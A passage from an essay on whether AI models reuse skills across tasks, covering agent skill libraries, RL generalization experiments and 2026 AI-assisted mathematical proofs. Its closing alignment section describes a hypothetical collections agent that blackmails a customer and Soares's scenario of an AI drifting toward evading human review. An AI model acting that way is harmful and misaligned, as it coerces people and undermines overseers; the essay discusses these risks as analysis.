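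It is less clear whether a model that trains on a single problem learns anything it can reuse. TTT-Discover measures only the best solution the model finds, so the changed weights could be useless for other problems. However, Yuksekgonul and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a model trained on one problem from a mathematics collection got better at others in it. To test their own models for this, one could give a trained model a second problem and check whether it finds a solution sooner than a copy that had not trained on the first.

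## Experiments on what AI agents can reuse from past tasks

Other researchers have tested directly whether solving one task helps an AI with the next. Many study agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. In these experiments, the model's weights usually stay fixed, and the agent saves what it learns in files called skills.

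### How an agent makes and uses a skill

A typical experiment has five steps:

1. The agent attempts a task, and its harness records what it does.
2. A model reads the record and writes a skill, which consists of a short description and either written instructions or a piece of code.
3. The harness stores the skill.
4. When a new task arrives, a search program compares it with the stored descriptions and shows the agent the closest few skills.
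5. The agent decides whether to use them and how.

An agent that saves skills from past tasks can fail when it writes a skill, when it looks for one or when it uses one. Suppose it has to email Priya the total of her taxi receipts for March, and discovers that the receipts put the day before the month. If it stores the whole job as "email Priya her March taxi total", the skill will hardly ever be useful again. "Be careful with dates" is too vague to help. "When sorting receipts, read 4/3 as 4 March" is better, but the search program may miss it when the next task is about hotel invoices, much as Gick and Holyoak's students failed to think of the fortress story. If the agent does find the skill, it may apply it to American receipts and get the dates wrong.

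### Early libraries

Some early systems of this kind stored thousands of items and hardly used them. LEGO-Prover, for example, writes proofs in a formal language and stores lemmas, small results that can serve as steps in larger proofs. In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) examined its published logs and found that it had learned more than 20,000 lemmas. Only about 6% of them were given to the model in its successful attempts, and only one appeared word for word in two proofs.

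The researchers also reran TroVE, a system that writes Python functions for mathematics questions and stores them for reuse. Across 3,201 questions, it kept 15 functions. Its correct solutions reused two of these, one of which tests whether a number is prime, three times in total. When they switched off reuse but still let TroVE make 15 attempts per question, it did better in three of the four subjects they tried.

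Both systems had scored higher than simpler methods, probably because they corrected failed attempts and, in TroVE's case, took a majority vote among many answers. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), a follow-up by the same researchers, tested LEGO-Prover with newer models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, and again found no direct reuse. With most of these models, LEGO-Prover proved more theorems than a simpler method in the same number of attempts, but each attempt used about 6 to 14 times as much computation. This advantage disappeared when both methods used equal computation.

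Berlot-Attwell and colleagues think the lemmas were too specific to the problems they came from. The tests may also have given the systems little to reuse. In their 2024 paper, they suspected that TroVE's questions had little in common beyond what standard software libraries already cover. If so, programmers had already written the most reusable functions.

### Whole tasks and subtasks

In *Break It Down, Pass It On*, Feng, Bijoy and colleagues (2026) tested whether skills transfer better when an agent makes them from smaller pieces of work. Many tasks involve smaller pieces such as finding files in a folder or attaching one to an email, but few involve emailing someone a taxi total.

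The researchers compared two agents. The whole-task agent works straight through a task and writes one skill at the end. The subtask agent plans, carries out and summarises one subtask at a time, and writes a skill for each. Each agent worked through a series of tasks under three conditions, with skills stored as text instructions, stored as Python functions or not stored at all. When the store contained skills, the harness gave the agent the five closest matches.

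Feng and colleagues ran both agents with 11 models, from small open ones to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tests included 417 tasks in nine simulated apps, 300 office tasks, and 92 data-analysis tasks with real scientific files. The table shows the average success rate in per cent.

| What the agent stored | Whole-task agent | Subtask agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22.1 | 24.8 |
| Text skills | 20.9 | 26.7 |
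| Code skills | 18.0 | 25.3 |

Compared with storing nothing, skills from whole tasks lowered the agent's performance by 1.2 percentage points with text and 4.1 with code, while skills from subtasks raised it by 1.9 points with text and 0.5 with code. These effects are small, and each average has a margin of error of about two points either way. However, the differences are more reliable than that margin suggests because every agent faced the same tasks. The pattern also held when the researchers reran four of the models with other instructions and a different task order.

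Breaking tasks into subtasks raised success by 2.7 points even when the agent stored nothing, which is more than the skills added. To check whether the skills also mattered, Feng and colleagues gave the subtask skills to the whole-task agent, which did better with them than with its own skills in all three sets of tasks.

The effects varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. On the app tasks, whole-task code skills reduced the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B from 27.3% to 1.0%, while whole-task text skills raised that of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B from 7.4% to 18.0%.

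A possible reason for text's advantage over code is that an agent can follow part of a written instruction and adapt the rest, while a function does the same thing each time. But the advantage may also depend on the model, since Gemini 3.1 Pro, by far the strongest model in the study, gained more from code. Its success rate as a subtask agent, averaged over the three sets of tasks, was 63.6% with nothing stored, 64.0% with text skills and 66.2% with code skills.

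### Measuring whether a skill will be useful

Feng and colleagues also propose a way to judge a store of skills without running the agent. Their score is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1, which a program calculates from how similar the skills' wording is to the task descriptions.

Specificity is the probability that a skill is at least as similar to its closest task as two randomly chosen tasks are to each other. A skill that resembles no task scores close to 0.

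Abstractness measures how evenly a skill's relevance is spread over the tasks. The program gives each task a share of the skill's relevance, proportional to e^(c/0.1), where c is the similarity between the task and the skill. Abstractness is e^H / N, where H is the entropy of the shares and N is the number of tasks. If the relevance is spread evenly over 20 of 100 tasks and the rest have almost none, e^H is about 20 and the abstractness is about 0.2.

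The skill for Priya's taxi total might have a specificity of 0.95 but an abstractness of only 0.02, so its utility would be 0.019. "Be careful with dates" might have a specificity of 0.1 and an abstractness of 0.9, for a utility of 0.09. The skill about reading the dates on receipts could have a higher utility than both, at 0.4, with a specificity of 0.8 and an abstractness of 0.5.

Agents did better on tasks for which they had retrieved skills with higher utility. From the group of tasks with the lowest-utility skills to the group with the highest, success rose from 14.0% to 24.5% for the whole-task agent and from 22.8% to 31.0% for the subtask agent. Feng and colleagues found the same relationship within each level of difficulty, so the fact that typical tasks are easier and also resemble more skills is unlikely to be the whole explanation. They also split each store in half by utility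 and reran the agents, which succeeded more often with the high-utility half.

Calculating the score requires descriptions of the tasks the agent will face, so the score is better suited to an office assistant with a steady stream of similar work than to a general intelligence facing problems that nobody foresaw. Whether a skill is worth keeping depends on the tasks that come later, as with the robot and its stored six-command routine.

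*SkillBrew* (Hu, Chu et al., 2026) tests a skill more directly by repeating tasks without it and measuring how much the result changes. If an agent succeeds in 60% of tasks with a skill and 65% without it, the skill is harmful and the agent should rewrite or delete it. Many systems only add skills and never run this check, so redundant and harmful ones build up. The drawback of the test is having to run so many tasks again.

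### Why skills help and when they stop helping

*Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied how skills change what an agent does. It tested two coding agents, one with GPT-5.3-Codex and one with Gemini 3.1 Pro, mostly on command-line tasks. The agents received nothing extra, a cleaned-up record of earlier attempts, or a skill that a model had distilled from the same record. In 528 matched comparisons, agents succeeded 61.9% of the time with a skill, 59.1% with nothing extra and 55.9% with the record.

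So having the experience mattered less than having it in a usable form. The records contained long explorations and dead ends, and agents that received them ran out of time in 10.6% of cases, compared with 1.7% for agents that received nothing. The skills also appear to come from earlier attempts at the same tasks. Reusing them should therefore be easier than the transfer between tasks that Feng and colleagues measured, yet the skills improved results by less than three points on average over having nothing.

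Jiang and colleagues had a language model classify how each skill affected the work. In 65.7% of cases, the skill gave the agent a reliable procedure, such as which tools to use in what order and what to check. It supplied a missing fact in only 4.5% of cases.

The skills helped most with routine mistakes. Failures in setting up the software fell from 5.3% of runs to 0.2%, and answers in the wrong format fell from 7.4% to 3.2%. The skills rarely helped an agent that needed to think about the problem differently, and failures from a wrong algorithm only fell from 8.3% to 7.4%.

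Skills also caused a new kind of failure. In 10% of runs with a skill, the agent ignored good advice or applied it where it didn't fit. Some skills were bad to begin with, because the model that wrote them had learned from failures without being told they were failures. In one test, Gemini's success rate was 50% without a skill. Skills based on three successes and two failures raised it to 74.6% if the model writing them was told which were which, but lowered it to 40% if it wasn't.

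In a separate experiment, the researchers gave agents between 5 and 100 skills to choose from. As the number grew, a smaller share of the skills they used were right for the task (3.3%, down from 29.6%), but their success rate went from 36.4% to 39.3%. The agents often opened several skills at once, so they may have found the right one among them or got some help from related ones. Many agents may also not have needed a skill. A search program that had to pick one skill out of 100 chose correctly 84% of the time when the other skills were random and 53% when they were similar to the right one.

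### Skills that worked for other models and tasks

In *Trace2Skill*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model build a skill from many attempts at tasks. The model examined each attempt separately, suggested a change to the skill after each one, and then merged the suggestions, favoring those that recurred. The researchers built skills this way from 200 spreadsheet-editing tasks and tested them on two sets of questions about tables.

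In the best case, a skill developed by a model with 35 billion parameters raised the score of a model with 122 billion from 23.7% to 81.4%. Across the two question sets, the two models and the different versions of the method, 43 of 48 scores were higher than those with the skill Trace2Skill started from. The largest loss was about ten points.

However, editing a spreadsheet and answering a question about a table both required the agent to open and read the same kind of file, because Ni and colleagues had converted the tables into spreadsheets. The larger model had already scored 74.7% on the same questions with a spreadsheet skill written by people at Anthropic, which suggests that the model's main difficulty was handling the files. In mathematics, where the models already did well, skills from one collection of problems changed scores on a 2026 school competition by between −1.2 and +5.5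 points.

*EvoSkill* (2026) describes a system that analyzes an agent's failures, proposes skills to prevent them and keeps those that improve results on a separate set of questions. Using Claude Opus 4.5, the system developed a skill for SealQA, a set of factual questions for which web searches return conflicting or unhelpful results. The skill requires the agent to consider other meanings of the terms in a question, consult several sources and check that its answer is complete before giving it. When Alzubi and colleagues used this skill unchanged on BrowseComp, another set of questions, accuracy rose from 43.5% to 48.8%.

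On 128 BrowseComp questions, the gain amounts to about seven more correct answers, which could be partly chance. Both tests consist of factual questions that require persistent web searching, so this is near transfer. But the advice is quite general, and a human researcher could follow it in a library.

The same skill can also help one model and harm another. In Ni and colleagues' spreadsheet-editing tests, Anthropic's skill raised the larger model's score from 27.7% to 48.3% but lowered the smaller model's from 19.0% to 9.7%. In *Skill Transfer*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest that a strong model fills in steps the skill leaves out, such as inspecting a file before changing it and checking the result afterwards, while a weak model skips them. They improved weak models' results by comparing strong and weak models' work and writing the missing steps into the skill. So the stored file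 may contain only part of the method, with the model supplying the rest.

### Strategies that models learn through training

A model can also store strategies in its weights. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, tested how far such strategies carry in mathematics. They trained a model on one kind of problem and then gave it problems that differed in one of three ways:

- Harder problems of a known kind. After learning to count the rectangles that fit inside an octagon, the model has to count those inside a twelve-sided figure.
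- Combinations of known skills. After practising separately on common factors of whole numbers and on the roots of polynomials, it has to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.
- Problems that need a new approach. After learning to count words by going through cases, it has to count the n-letter words one can make from n − 1 copies each of A, B and C. It is easier to count all 3ⁿ words and subtract the three that would need n copies of one letter. For n = 5, that gives 243 − 3 = 240.

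Sun and colleagues mainly used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, and trained it with reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems at a time. Training on easy logic puzzles raised its accuracy on harder ones by 53 points, but the gain in geometry was only 8 points. Accuracy on problems that combined two skills mostly rose by 6 points or less, even when the model had become good at both. On problems that needed a new approach, accuracy usually stayed near zero. In one case, it fell from 70% to 40% after the model practised the familiar method, which looks like negative transfer.

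Some problems in the last group don't test for a new approach, at least for some models. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) tested a different model of about the same size on 100 of them. The model could solve 42 before any special training, and no version of it could solve another 34, so only about 24 could show whether training helped.

Combining skills has proved easier in programming than in mathematics. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. The model practised separately on features such as a moving box and gravity. When it first had to combine two features, it wrote a correct program 60 to 70% of the time, compared with almost never before training. The researchers suggest that one can often combine programs by joining their parts, while combining two mathematical strategies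 may take a new idea. The model still almost always failed when the test needed a different kind of solution, such as one for a ball that repeats the same path forever.

The same study found that training can teach a model a method it seemed not to have. The researchers invented a small programming language for sorting coloured tapes, based on an old computer game. On one type of puzzle, the model failed all 128 attempts at every problem. The researchers first rewarded it for passing some of the tests and later only for passing them all. For about 450 steps of this later training, it solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, but then its success rate rose sharply and it eventually solved them all. The same approach failed on a harder type of puzzle.

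Practice on some other puzzles could replace the early rewards. Puzzles about finding colour patterns prepared the model for the target puzzles, which also involved patterns, but equally difficult puzzles that treated the colours as digits of a number did not. This fits Thorndike and Woodworth's idea that practice on one task helps with another when the two share elements.

Researchers disagree about whether a model can learn to combine skills through reinforcement learning alone. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had seen examples of two-part problems learned to solve problems with three to five parts. A model that could do the individual parts but had seen no combined examples made no progress. According to the paper, earlier work reached the opposite conclusion.

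How skills are combined also matters. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The models then solved puzzles with more numbers and with arrangements they had not practised. They learned balanced calculations such as (a + b) × (c − d) sooner than deeply nested ones, and kept struggling with forms such as a − (b × (c + d)).

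Training on related skills may not be enough for a task that requires an operation the model has never practised. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) trained models to arrange numbers in a search tree, a branching structure that makes them quick to find. This training helped little with search trees for points in several dimensions, because those trees also require splitting the points along a chosen dimension.

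Training on more varied solutions may help a model solve new problems. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) compares two copies of a model with 7 billion parameters. One was trained on 50,000 solutions that used varied strategies and the other on 50,000 that were more alike, and both then had the same reinforcement learning. Given up to 64 attempts at each of 500 new OMEGA problems, the copy trained on varied solutions solved 45.4% and the other solved 39.4%. Some of these problems required combining methods and others required new approaches, so the gain may come mostly from the problems that required combining methods.

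Newer models do better on OMEGA as a whole. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion parameters scored 38.9%, while Olmo 3.1 Think, an open model of the same size, scored 53.4%. But these overall scores don't separate the three kinds of problem. The models in the training experiments were much weaker than those that solved open mathematical problems in 2026, so their failures on new approaches are not good evidence of a limit on AI in general.

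## What recent mathematical discoveries took from earlier work

OMEGA's hardest problems required an approach the model had not practised, but people had written the problems and knew the answers. Open problems in mathematics are a better place to look for new approaches, and AI systems solved many of them in 2026. For each discovery, we can ask which earlier methods it used, what it added, and whether anyone has reused the addition since.

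### Combining, exploring and transforming

Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex, distinguished three kinds of creativity. Combining joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, like the magnet and the string. Exploring finds something nobody had noticed within an established way of thinking, such as a new chess opening. Transforming changes the rules so that people can have ideas the old rules excluded. Mathematicians did this in the nineteenth century when they dropped one of Euclid's axioms and arrived at new geometries. For Boden, an idea that the familiar rules could have produced is new but not radically original.

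This scale is only rough, because it depends on which rules one has in mind. Every correct proof follows the rules of logic, so no proof transforms those, but quite a few might transform what specialists in a field normally do.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asks whether creativity can have a method. He sorts existing theories into four groups, which attribute creativity to a method, to innate structure in the mind, to something mysterious such as the unconscious, or to chance. His own view builds on Louis Pasteur's remark that chance favours the prepared mind. Nothing guarantees a creative result, but people can make one more likely by mastering what others already know. Harnad admits that this formula for creativity is "the most uncreative one imaginable", but he recommends it because new ideas tend to be recombinations of old ones and only someone who knows a field can recognise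 a valuable idea. Looking for analogies also helps, though most lead nowhere.

### Cantor's diagonal argument

In 1891 the mathematician Georg Cantor published a short argument that some infinite collections are too large to list. Suppose someone claims to have a numbered list of all endless sequences of 0s and 1s. The first sequence begins 0000, the second 1111, the third 0101 and the fourth 1001. Cantor takes the first digit of the first sequence, the second digit of the second and so on down the diagonal, which gives a sequence beginning 0101. He then swaps each 0 for a 1 and each 1 for a 0, so the new sequence begins 1010. It differs from the first sequence in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and so on, so it isn't on the list. The same argument works on any other list, so no list can include every sequence.

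Forty years later, Kurt Gödel used the trick to show that systems of arithmetic can't prove every truth about numbers. He listed all the properties of numbers that such a system can express, then considered the property a number n has if the system can't prove that n has the nth property on the list. This property is also on the list, say in place q. If the system could prove that q has the property, then by definition q would lack it, and the system would have proved something false. So a system that proves only truths can't prove that q has the property, which means that q does have it.

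Alan Turing applied the trick to computing machines in 1936. If a method could pick out all the machines that print 0s and 1s for ever, one could build a machine that finds the nth of these, runs it until it prints its nth digit, and prints the opposite. The new machine would also print for ever, so it would be one of these machines, say the kth, and its kth digit would have to be the opposite of itself. So no such method can exist. Post's creative sets and the sequence that Legg built to contradict a predictor depend on the same trick.

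Cantor's argument therefore proved useful far beyond the problem he devised it for. But Gödel and Turing each had to invent something before they could apply it. Gödel found a way to number statements and proofs so that arithmetic could refer to them, and Turing precisely defined a computing machine. Each combined Cantor's argument with a new idea that was arguably just as original.

The mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota thought such reuse was normal. In a 1996 talk, he recalled a number theorist who complained that Paul Erdős relied on the same few tricks in all his work. Rota then read some of David Hilbert's papers closely and found that even Hilbert had only a few tricks. He also passed on the physicist Richard Feynman's advice to keep a dozen favourite problems in mind and try every new trick on each of them. Feynman's advice is a meta-level method for noticing where a known trick applies,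 which most of Gick and Holyoak's students failed to do.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how far the number of primes below x can differ from its predicted value. This depends on the zeros of the zeta function, the inputs at which the function equals 0. The hypothesis is that all the relevant zeros lie on one line in the complex plane, where the real part is 1/2. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that if this is true, the number of primes stays as close to its predicted value as possible.

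A weaker result came first, on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8. This limits the error in estimating the number of primes below 10¹⁶ to roughly 10¹⁴, compared with about 10⁸ under the full hypothesis. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the number theorist Alexander Dunn calls the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", some of which he had helped to develop. Mathematicians had long expected such a proof to need new concepts. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI's proof also contains a new sieve, a tool for filtering whole numbers, but that its stated main contribution is making two existing methods compatible. On Boden's scale, the proof mostly combines existing ideas.

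On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the full hypothesis with Claude. He had wanted to work on the problem since he was a student, and had tried to learn every tool that might one day help. When he read another of OpenAI's October proofs, he recognised it as a version of an argument by Sergei Stepanov with one important part missing. His approach was very close to what Feynman recommended.

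Stepanov's 1969 argument proves a counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. The proof comes down to showing that certain equations don't have too many solutions. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 roots, counting a root that occurs 20 times as 20 roots. If someone can build a polynomial of that degree that has every solution of the equation as a root 20 times over, the equation has at most 50 solutions, and more repetitions at the same degree would lower that limit.

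Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated root. Mathematicians normally detect repeated roots by differentiating, and nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of the announcement, in which Alpöge says that he and Claude used theta lifts instead. A theta lift is a standard operation that turns one kind of highly symmetric function into another, and each lift in a chain serves as one repetition. Claude suggested that the chain should have about √X lifts for primes up to X, which is about a million lifts for primes up to a trillion.

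The version in Liu (2026), *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, shows why the length matters. The proof finds upper and lower bounds for a large determinant, a single number calculated from a table of numbers. Apart from small errors, the upper bound is proportional to A − mR and the lower bound to A, where A is a large term, m is the length of the chain, and R measures how far a certain sum over primes exceeds its expected value. Since the lower bound can't exceed the upper one, R can't be larger than the errors divided by m. With m at about √X, R is small enough to rule out any zero to the right of the line. A symmetry of the zeta function then rules out zeros to the left.

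Much of the proof came from earlier work. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that turn the estimate into the theorem. The estimate also draws on established theory, and Liu's version, about 700 pages long, cites published results for whatever it doesn't prove. The new part is how Alpöge and Claude combined Stepanov's idea, the determinant and the chain of lifts. Using a standard operation a million times in a row also looks like exploration in Boden's sense, since it follows existing rules somewhere nobody had been.

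The credit is hard to divide between Alpöge and Claude. Alpöge says that he combined two ideas from a simpler problem to bring the work to the right setting, and that Claude then made dozens of suggestions that amazed him.

### Who has reused the proof

The method was general from the start, since Alpöge and Claude's proof also covers Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe how primes are distributed among groups such as the numbers ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9. Nine days later, two papers, one by Liu and one by Axiom Math (2026), extended the method to many larger number systems, such as the numbers a + b√2 where a and b are fractions. Axiom Math's paper, *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields*, keeps the plan of estimating one determinant from above and below, but it needed three further results from the literature to estimate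 the main term and the errors in the new setting.

Mathematicians had reused ideas just as quickly in October. *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions* (Thorner, 2026) used the strategy of recent work on another problem, Artin's conjecture, to obtain a weaker result for every number system of this kind. An AI system wrote the proofs in Lean. Compared with the earlier work, the hardest part was formalising an older theory by David Kazhdan and Samuel Patterson so that it covered all the cases.

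This is fast transfer, but so far it has stayed near the original problem. People also need time to understand a proof before they can use its ideas elsewhere. The original proof was about 17 million lines of Lean. Within five days, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude had cut it to about 76,000 lines, which the mathematician Michael Rubinstein then checked. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a draft guide for human readers, is 265 pages long and still assumes thirteen statements without proving them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a much shorter derivation, but it too leaves out the main arithmetic estimate.

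### Faster Fourier transforms and multiplication

To multiply 1234 by 5678 on paper, one multiplies every digit of the first number by every digit of the second, which takes 16 small multiplications. For two numbers with a million digits each, it takes a trillion. *What AI math is like* (2026) explains the faster method that computer scientists have used for decades:

1. Write the digits of each number as a list, with zeros added to make room for the answer. Here each list has eight entries.
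2. Apply a Fourier transform to each list. This turns it into another list of the same length, from which one can recover the original.
3. Multiply the two new lists entry by entry, which takes only eight multiplications.
4. Reverse the transform. The result is 0, 5, 16, 34, 60, 61, 52, 32.
5. Carry the tens, as in ordinary addition, to get 7,006,652.

The method saves time only if the transform is quick. The fast Fourier transform, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, repeatedly splits a list in half, so it needs about n log n steps for n entries. For a million entries, that is about 20 million steps instead of a trillion.

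In October, OpenAI released algorithms that compute the transform and multiply whole numbers in slightly fewer than n log n steps. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes the new transform as taking n(log n)^0.9999999999999 steps. Even for a list with one entry for every atom in the observable universe, that reduces the number of steps by less than one part in a trillion.

Yet it may have surprised experts more than any other result in the release. The mathematician David Harvey had found the first n log n multiplication algorithm with Joris van der Hoeven in 2019, and most specialists believed nobody could do better. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, Harvey (2026) writes that most of OpenAI's other results "were at least supposed to be true", unlike this one, and credits the model with brilliant ideas.

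On 24 November, OpenAI settled how fast the transform can be in the standard theoretical model, where each step forms a weighted sum of two numbers already available. According to Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, the minimum number of steps is about n times the square root of log n. For a million entries, the square root reduces the factor multiplying n from 20 to about 4.5. But the new algorithms' fixed overhead is enormous, so they have no practical use for now.

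For Harnad, a creative result has to be unexpected as well as new and valuable, and these results easily meet that standard. That doesn't make them transformations in Boden's sense. OpenAI's model kept the same definition of the problem and the same way of counting steps, and found something where experts believed there was nothing to find. Fairly ordinary methods can also produce a surprising answer, so the experts' surprise is weak evidence about how new the methods were. Aaronson expects mathematicians to do "all sorts of new things" with the ideas in the October papers once they understand them, but at the time hardly anyone understood them.

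### The invariant subspace problem

When a globe spins, the points on its axis stay where they are. Similarly, every linear transformation of a space with finitely many dimensions maps at least one line into itself, if one allows complex numbers, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras explains in *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026). Mathematicians use such lines to break a complicated transformation into simpler pieces.

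The invariant subspace problem asks whether something like this also holds in a Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional space in which lengths and angles still make sense. The transformation no longer needs to preserve a line. It is enough if it maps some smaller part of the space into itself, apart from the single point zero. (The part must be a closed subspace, which means roughly that it is flat, passes through zero and has no missing edge.)

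One can think of a point in this space as an endless list of numbers. A simple transformation shifts every entry one place to the right and puts a 0 in front, so that (5, 2, 7, …) becomes (0, 5, 2, 7, …). This transformation has an invariant part, because any list that starts with 0 still starts with 0 after the shift. A counterexample must have no invariant part, which means that from any list except all zeros, one can get as close as one likes to every other list by applying the transformation repeatedly and adding up multiples of the results.

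On 2 December 2026, Anthropic published a five-page paper by Claude that constructs such a transformation. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes it for lay readers as a stack of tiny shifting blocks, so its basic components were familiar. So was the idea of looking for a counterexample, since Per Enflo and Charles Read had found counterexamples decades earlier in Banach spaces, a wider class of spaces where angles may not be defined. The audit therefore checked whether Claude's formal proof concerns Hilbert spaces, and found that it does. Claude contributed an arrangement of blocks that still works when the space has angles.

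It is too early to know whether anyone will reuse this arrangement. The transformation served its purpose just by existing, much like the function that improved Erdős's bound in the TTT-Discover experiments. The way Claude built the transformation is more likely to carry over to other problems than the transformation itself.

### Less famous results and failed attempts

Famous successes are a poor sample of how AI systems solve problems. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's October release covers 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems its model attempted. By OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 6% of all the problems it attempted. Perhaps the other problems needed different kinds of ideas, or perhaps they were just harder, but we can't tell which from the successes alone.

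A finished proof also doesn't show how anyone found it. OpenAI published its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the problems. Alpöge first wrote a fuller account of how he and Claude had found the pieces amid great confusion, but replaced it with a short timeline on a colleague's advice. Roitblat's point about test scores applies to proofs too, since a model could reach the same proof by trying a standard list of techniques or by seeing early what the problem needed.

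At least one result in the release, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, looks less like a synthesis of known ideas. The conjecture implies that many optimisation problems are hard even if an approximate answer will do. Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who had worked towards a proof for much of her career, read the new one on the night it came out. Aaronson, in *Shtetl-Optimized*, quotes her as saying that it "invents a completely new bizarre code", unlike the codes that researchers in the field normally use. A code here is a way of writing a message with enough redundancy to reveal errors. This may be the closest of these cases to a transformation, but Moshkovitz was giving a first impression, and she also suspected that a proof with a more natural code might exist.

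Some of the new results already depend on one another. The model showed that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Its proof uses two other results from the same release, and four papers in the release cite the proof about the zeros of the zeta function. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, has tried to encourage people to reuse the new work too. In *An experimental AI-math challenge*, Tao (2026) invited readers to explore some of the new arguments through an older problem in number theory, using AI to help them understand the mathematics instead of replacing that understanding.

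An earlier study covers more problems and reports more of the failures. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (2025), Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. It matched the best known result on most of them, improved on several and fell short on others, including some problems about primes whose structure it struggled to exploit.

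The four researchers used AlphaEvolve in two ways. In search mode, they looked for one good construction, such as an arrangement of balls in a particular dimension. AlphaEvolve wrote programs that each had a limited time to improve on the best construction so far. As the search went on, programs that were good at small refinements replaced those that had made large gains early. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a way for 593 equal balls to touch a central ball of the same size, one more than the previous record. That arrangement provides little information about 12 dimensions, and a program for refining a nearly perfect arrangement may be useless at the start of another search.

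In generalizer mode, AlphaEvolve had to write one program that produced a good construction for any size, and the program was scored across many sizes. Finding a general pattern was harder than finding a single answer, but it led to some of the most interesting results. One problem asks for the smallest set of points in a finite grid that contains a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found a general pattern in three dimensions that slightly improved on the best known sets. Deep Think, another Google system, then proved that the pattern works, and AlphaProof formalized the proof in Lean. On a related problem, Tao got the initial idea for a new family of constructions from AlphaEvolve's output, then developed and proved it himself in a separate paper.

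## What the answer changes for AI alignment

Alignment researchers want to know in advance how an AI system will behave, which is harder if it needs a new solution for each problem. An AI agent with access to a company's email may carry out a surprising plan before anyone has looked at it. A surprising proof is fairly safe by comparison, because people can check it before they rely on it.

Suppose a company has an agent that collects unpaid invoices, and someone has read the records of its first thousand cases. Those records are good evidence of what it will do next if it always sends two reminders and then telephones, but much weaker evidence if it works out an approach for each customer. The next customer's emails may contain an embarrassing secret, and the agent may notice for the first time that threatening to reveal it would get the money sooner. Wang accepts that his own design is less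 predictable in this way.

An agent that treats every customer differently may still use the same general process each time. If so, researchers might be able to inspect that process or change its goal.

### Predicting the result but not the steps

Eliezer Yudkowsky has long used chess to explain what people can predict about an agent more capable than they are. Anyone who could predict all of a grandmaster's moves could play equally well by making those moves herself. A weaker player can't predict the moves, but she can be confident that the grandmaster will beat her, because she knows he wants to win and is good at it. Similarly, people dealing with a very capable AI might foresee that it will reach its goal but not how.

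This makes it important to know the goal. The chess player knows what her opponent wants, but developers shape an AI system's goals indirectly, through training, and can't simply look them up. They do have other protections, such as requiring approval before the invoice agent sends anything, which they can do without predicting its messages. But approval only helps if the person giving it can tell a good plan from a bad one.

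*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023) argues that even careful experiments may mislead researchers. It describes general intelligence as a component, either present or absent in a system, that works out how to act in any environment. While this component is weak, specialised habits control most of what the system does. Safety techniques that work only on those habits would then look successful, but would fail once the general component took over.

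The essay supports its all-or-nothing view by comparing general intelligence to a computer's ability to run any program, which a machine either has or lacks. But Levin search is fully general and still far too slow to be dangerous. In practice, a general method's speed is what matters, and speed comes in degrees.

The essay also claims that language models only fill in templates they learned in training. On this view, they can add 3 to "vulpnftj" after reading that vulpnftj is −1 because they already have a template for variables. This claim is hard to reconcile with the solvers Astra wrote for unfamiliar games, or with the proofs of 2026. If general intelligence is a separate component, current models probably have some of it, so researchers can already study it.

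### Deception without a deceptive part

In *Deep Deceptiveness*, Nate Soares (2023) explains how a system could come to deceive people even though nobody trained it to and no single part of it is deceptive. He imagines an AI that designs microscopic machines and sends instructions for experiments to a laboratory. Its developers have trained it so that any thought about deceiving them stops as soon as it forms.

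The AI prepares an unusually long set of instructions and runs a routine check for what could go wrong. It notices that long instructions lead to long delays. The delays happen because people review the instructions, but whenever the AI starts to think about that, its training stops it.

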